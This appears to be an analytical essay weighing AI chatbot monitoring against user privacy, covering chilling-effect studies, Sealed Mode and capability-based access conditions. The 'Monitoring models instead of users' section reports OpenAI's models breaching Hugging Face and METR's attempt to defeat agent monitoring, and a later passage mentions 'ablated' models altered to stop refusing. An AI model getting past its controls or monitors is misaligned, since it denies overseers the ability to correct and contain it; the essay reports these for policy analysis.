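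If nobody can trace a credential to a person, a thief can copy it many times without anyone noticing. An ordinary identity check wouldn't stop an intruder who uses a real employee's stolen login. Requiring the employee to plug in a physical security key would do more, since it might keep the intruder out. A man who uses the service under his own name would pass any check, and knowing his name would help the police only if somebody had a reason to call them.

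Restricting access to the most capable models is simpler, and Anthropic did this when it first released Mythos only to selected organisations. An intruder without an account then has to break into one of those organisations first, but each approved login becomes more valuable to steal. Restriction also shuts out people who would use the model for defence. Krikorian would rather expand access to powerful tools than restrict it for security, and his own example supports him. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program needs a bug-finding model as much as Mozilla does, and is much less likely to be given access.

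A filter inside a TEE might catch the intruder about as well as ordinary monitoring does if it can keep a history and send an alert, and if the provider also improves login security and limits access to the strongest models. Nobody has tested that combination against real attackers. None of these measures replaces a person who reads the man's message and decides to call the police.

The main weakness in the argument for reading chats differs between the two cases. Monitoring probably works against hackers, but there may be less intrusive ways to stop them. When someone confides a plan for violence, there is no good substitute for reading the chat, but there is little evidence that reading prevents violence.

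The last premise, that the gain outweighs the loss, depends on how many innocent people's conversations the provider has to read to find one dangerous person, and for rare crimes nearly every alert is false. Christakis and Swire write that it is far from clear that a provider should by default have access to every prompt and answer. Much of the dispute is about whether to accept that default, which determines whether privacy advocates have to justify making a service unreadable or the provider has to justify each kind of access.

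### The case for privacy

Privacy advocates need four premises of their own:

1. People tell chatbots things that they tell almost nobody else.
2. Stored chats get leaked, demanded or reused.
3. People who think someone is watching ask fewer questions.
4. Rules and promises can't prevent these harms well enough, so the provider has to be unable to read.

There is good evidence that people confide in chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. EFF lists other prompts that few people would want a stranger to see, such as those asking how to escape an abusive relationship or protect oneself at a protest. Companies also encourage people to confide in chatbots. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty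 in the Age of Corporate AI*, argues that chatbots and AI companions lead people to share what they would otherwise write only in a diary.

Radsch is more worried that a few corporations will shape how people think, and that the law gives people no enforceable right to freedom of thought. Sealed hardware does little about this, because a company that can't read a conversation still trains the model that writes half of it. It also leaves outsiders with fewer transcripts to check for signs that the model is manipulating people.

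Stored chats have already leaked from AI hosts, and a court has ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of them. Even providers with excellent security teams are vulnerable. According to thezvi, testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack, where much of the company's work happens, through weaknesses in other companies' software. Staff might discuss a flagged customer conversation in an internal chat tool, though such a tool isn't where customers' conversations are stored.

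Stored chats can be reused without a break-in. A company may train its next model on them or use them to choose advertisements, and a government may search them for something that nobody had in mind when the user typed them. AI makes this much easier. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* gives an example from banking. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them. People have had some privacy because nobody had time to look. Language models remove that limit, so an archive of chats that seems harmless today could become easy to search.

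### Whether being watched changes what people ask

EFF asserts that users would be "chilled" in what they ask an AI if their chats had no legal protection. The best evidence for such effects comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied this in 2016 by counting views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months before and after the revelations. Views fell by nearly 30% after June 2013. He also tracked other groups of articles to check that people weren't simply using Wikipedia less.

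Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's published figures for 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had raters score how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskier terms declined modestly after June 2013. Outside the United States, searches also declined modestly for terms that the raters considered personally sensitive.

Both studies compare the periods before and after a news event, so other events may have contributed. Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided this problem in a 2016 experiment with 255 people. She reminded randomly chosen participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online. She then showed everyone a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment. Among those who had seen the reminder, people who believed most others disagreed with them were less willing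 to say what they thought.

These results make some self-censorship on chatbots likely, but they don't show how much. All three studies concern government surveillance, and none involved a chatbot. People may care less about a company's filter than about a spy agency, or they may care more, because they tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box. By OpenAI's count, more than a million people a week were discussing suicide with its chatbot even though the company could read every word, so the effect is clearly far from total. But that count can't include people who decided not to bring it up.

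The studies also don't show who stopped searching. A fall in searches about bombs could mean that students gave up on an essay or that a few dangerous people became more careful. Supporters of monitoring would call the second effect deterrence, but it might mean that the man with the plan for Friday says nothing to the chatbot and carries out the plan anyway.

A provider could test fairly cheaply whether people ask different things when they think staff may read their chats. It could tell half of a group of volunteers that staff may read their flagged chats, tell the other half that nobody can, and, with the volunteers' permission, compare what the two groups ask. Meta can't get the answer by comparing its ordinary chatbot with Incognito Chat, because it can't see what people type in Incognito Chat.

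The remaining premise is that chats are private only if the provider is unable to read them. *The Surveillance State*, a commentary by the law firm FRB Law, suggests a less drastic remedy for court orders. The firm considers an order to keep everyone's chats a seizure. If courts issue such orders anyway, it wants the saved chats encrypted separately, with a log of each access and automatic deletion when the case ends. The government would need a specific warrant to read any of them. If courts worked this way, a readable service could be fairly private, but they mostly don't yet, so a user who needs protection now can't rely on these safeguards. The argument for making services unreadable is therefore strong against storing chats for months, but weaker against a filter that checks each message without storing it, since nothing remains for a thief or a court to obtain later.

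### Monitoring models instead of users

Moxie Marlinspike rejects the usual form of monitoring altogether. He explained why in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 10 October 2026, published on 25 November as Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)* (2026). According to Constantin, he said that AI companies are building a larger and more efficient system of mass surveillance than any in history. He argued that a chat, though it feels like talking with a friend, is really "a huge group chat" with many unseen members. Contractors do read real ChatGPT conversations, which gives his claim some support.

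Marlinspike proposes instead that narrow models check the general ones for bad tendencies. Cowen asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts, pointing out that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Marlinspike replied that it does.

Cowen's example supports watching the models rather than scoring users for bad intentions, which would have been useless because no customer had told those models to break into Hugging Face. But the breach also shows that a capable model can get past the controls around it. A second model that watches the first is another such control, so it might be defeated too. In October, thezvi wrote "More work left to do" about the evaluator METR's attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

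The proposal works less well when a person misuses an obedient model. Suppose a company trains a narrow detector for "helps with a break-in". When an intruder asks the model for help and gets it, the detector raises an alarm. The alarm is formally about the model, but the detector had to read the intruder's requests to raise it. Anyone who learns which account it came from also learns something about the intruder, so the company is monitoring users again.

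Marlinspike could omit the user's account from the alarm, so that the company could respond only by retraining its model. This would protect future victims better than the current one. Retraining also fails if each request is harmless by itself, because a model that refused all routine questions about server administration would be useless to honest administrators.

He may be willing to accept that. According to the programme's summary, he thinks law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. Many people think the same about their homes and telephones, and accept that some crimes go undetected so that nobody watches everyone. This view is harder to hold about a tool that finds security flaws for free than about a man who has typed a threat into what he thinks of as a diary.

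### Misusers who go elsewhere

Another objection to monitoring is that determined misusers can avoid it. Companies publish the parameters of some capable models, known as open-weight models, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that no provider watches. The *Complex Systems* podcast discusses "ablated" versions, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. If a serious attacker can use one of these models, monitoring might catch only careless people while reducing everyone else's privacy.

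The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates are now about a year old, and the gap in hacking ability may differ from the gap on the general tests behind such figures.

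A delay of a few months can still be useful. Mozilla got Mythos before the public did and could start fixing Firefox at once. If an open-weight model of equal ability appears five months later, the flaws Mythos found should already be gone from up-to-date browsers, and an attacker who waited for the open model would find far fewer. Monitoring the closed model during those five months protects this head start. It helps less with old machines that nobody updates, because their flaws will still be there when the open model arrives.

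Attackers also don't always switch to a model of their own when they could. The groups in Anthropic's threat reports used Claude even though the company bans attackers, and some stole keys to do so. Presumably the hosted model was better or more convenient. But these are only the attackers Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from them how many others had already switched.

Switching also has risks. Few people own hardware that can run the largest open-weight models, so many would rent it. The Dragos experiment suggests that if an attacker pastes stolen passwords into a cheap host's chatbot, someone else may steal them.

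The objection that criminals can switch to an unmonitored model applies to privacy as well, since a frightened employee or a journalist can also switch. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* describes Marlinspike's service, Confer, as another option because it encrypts chats with a key that stays on the user's device. Supporters of monitoring can therefore argue that nobody has to use a readable service, though in practice most people will use the chatbot already on their phone. The availability of alternatives weakens the case for monitoring skilled attackers who can wait, but it hardly affects the case for monitoring people who act on impulse and would not set up a server first.

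### Christakis's Sealed Mode

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, proposed a compromise in March 2026 called Sealed Mode. It is a type of conversation in which the provider limits its own access from the moment the user starts typing, through the design of the system and not just through its terms of service. As Christakis and Swire describe it, Sealed Mode has six elements:

- The provider doesn't train models on the chat.
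- No person reviews it, apart from narrowly defined exceptions with the user's consent.
- The chatbot may remember the user, but its memory stays inside the sealed environment.
- The provider draws no advertising signals from the content.
- Strict limits apply to how long it keeps anything.
- The strength of the encryption depends on the setting.

Christakis and Swire find that Meta's Incognito Chat comes close to this proposal. It goes further on memory, since it keeps no memory at all. Meta's public documents don't mention advertising, but Christakis and Swire infer that a company can't base ads on text it can't read.

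Safety teams would object to the exception for human review because it depends on the user's consent. A worried user or a customer disputing a ban may agree to a review, but someone planning harm won't. Companies would also have commercial objections, because they would lose training data and possibly advertising income. Privacy professionals could push in the other direction. IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs*, the programme for a conference session with Christakis, suggests that privacy teams should ask providers for Sealed Mode and zero retention.

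Christakis doesn't want the same encryption everywhere. He distinguishes three settings, because a chatbot inherits whatever the service around it has already promised.

| Setting | Christakis's reasoning | Who would object, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude | The company has made no earlier promise of encryption, so it can choose | Marlinspike, because the company could keep scoring everyone's chats |
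| Chatbot inside an encrypted messenger, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp | Users already expect that the company can't read their messages, and the chatbot shouldn't weaken that | Police and child protection groups, because the company can't report a threat it can't read; EFF, because a TEE offers less than encryption between two phones |
| Business or health service | The right protection depends on the rules and needs of that field | Providers of the strongest models, if a customer wants no monitoring over time |

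This fits how people use these products. Someone who has trusted WhatsApp for years would reasonably be shocked to learn that one of their contacts was passing everything to Meta. But it means the man is treated differently depending on which app he opens, even though his former business partner is in the same danger either way.

An earlier promise is also a weak basis for a chatbot's privacy, because the company can withdraw it. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages. It said very few people had turned the option on. Some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child safety groups. If a chatbot's privacy depends on the promises of the app around it, a government that wants readable chats can first press the company to drop those promises.

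### Stricter conditions for the most capable models

The other compromise is to base the conditions on what a model can do. Anyone could use an ordinary model in a sealed mode unconditionally. For the few models that could seriously help an attacker, the provider would require identity checks, stored records or an alert that leaves the sealed hardware. Anthropic's 30-day rule already works roughly like this, since it covers only Mythos and the Fable models. This approach suits the intruder's case, where the danger comes from the tool.

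Banks and law firms have already objected to the stored records, and Anthropic has made some concessions. Krikorian would probably object to such conditions more generally. He describes the central question in AI as whether people own the technology or rent it from a handful of companies, and the conditions give those companies more power over their customers. Some security specialists would object instead that the conditions cover too little, because attackers can do much of their work in small steps on weaker models, which would be exempt.

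Somebody also has to decide which models count. A provider has a commercial reason to set the threshold high, and a government may act abruptly. After Fable was unavailable for a few weeks in mid-2026, thezvi complained in *AI #175* that the system was still "fully ad hoc" and that a model could now be ordered offline at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. A published threshold with a right of appeal would address part of this complaint.

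Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the conditions could apply to a model only until anyone can download one that is equally good at hacking. After that, monitoring would mostly affect customers who have no reason to switch. Safety teams could reply that a hosted model would still attract less skilled criminals because it is easier to use than a downloaded one, and that the records might expose a campaign already under way. Privacy advocates would answer that temporary surveillance powers often become permanent. Neither the conditions nor their expiry would affect the man with the plan for Friday, because he can type it into any chatbot, however old.
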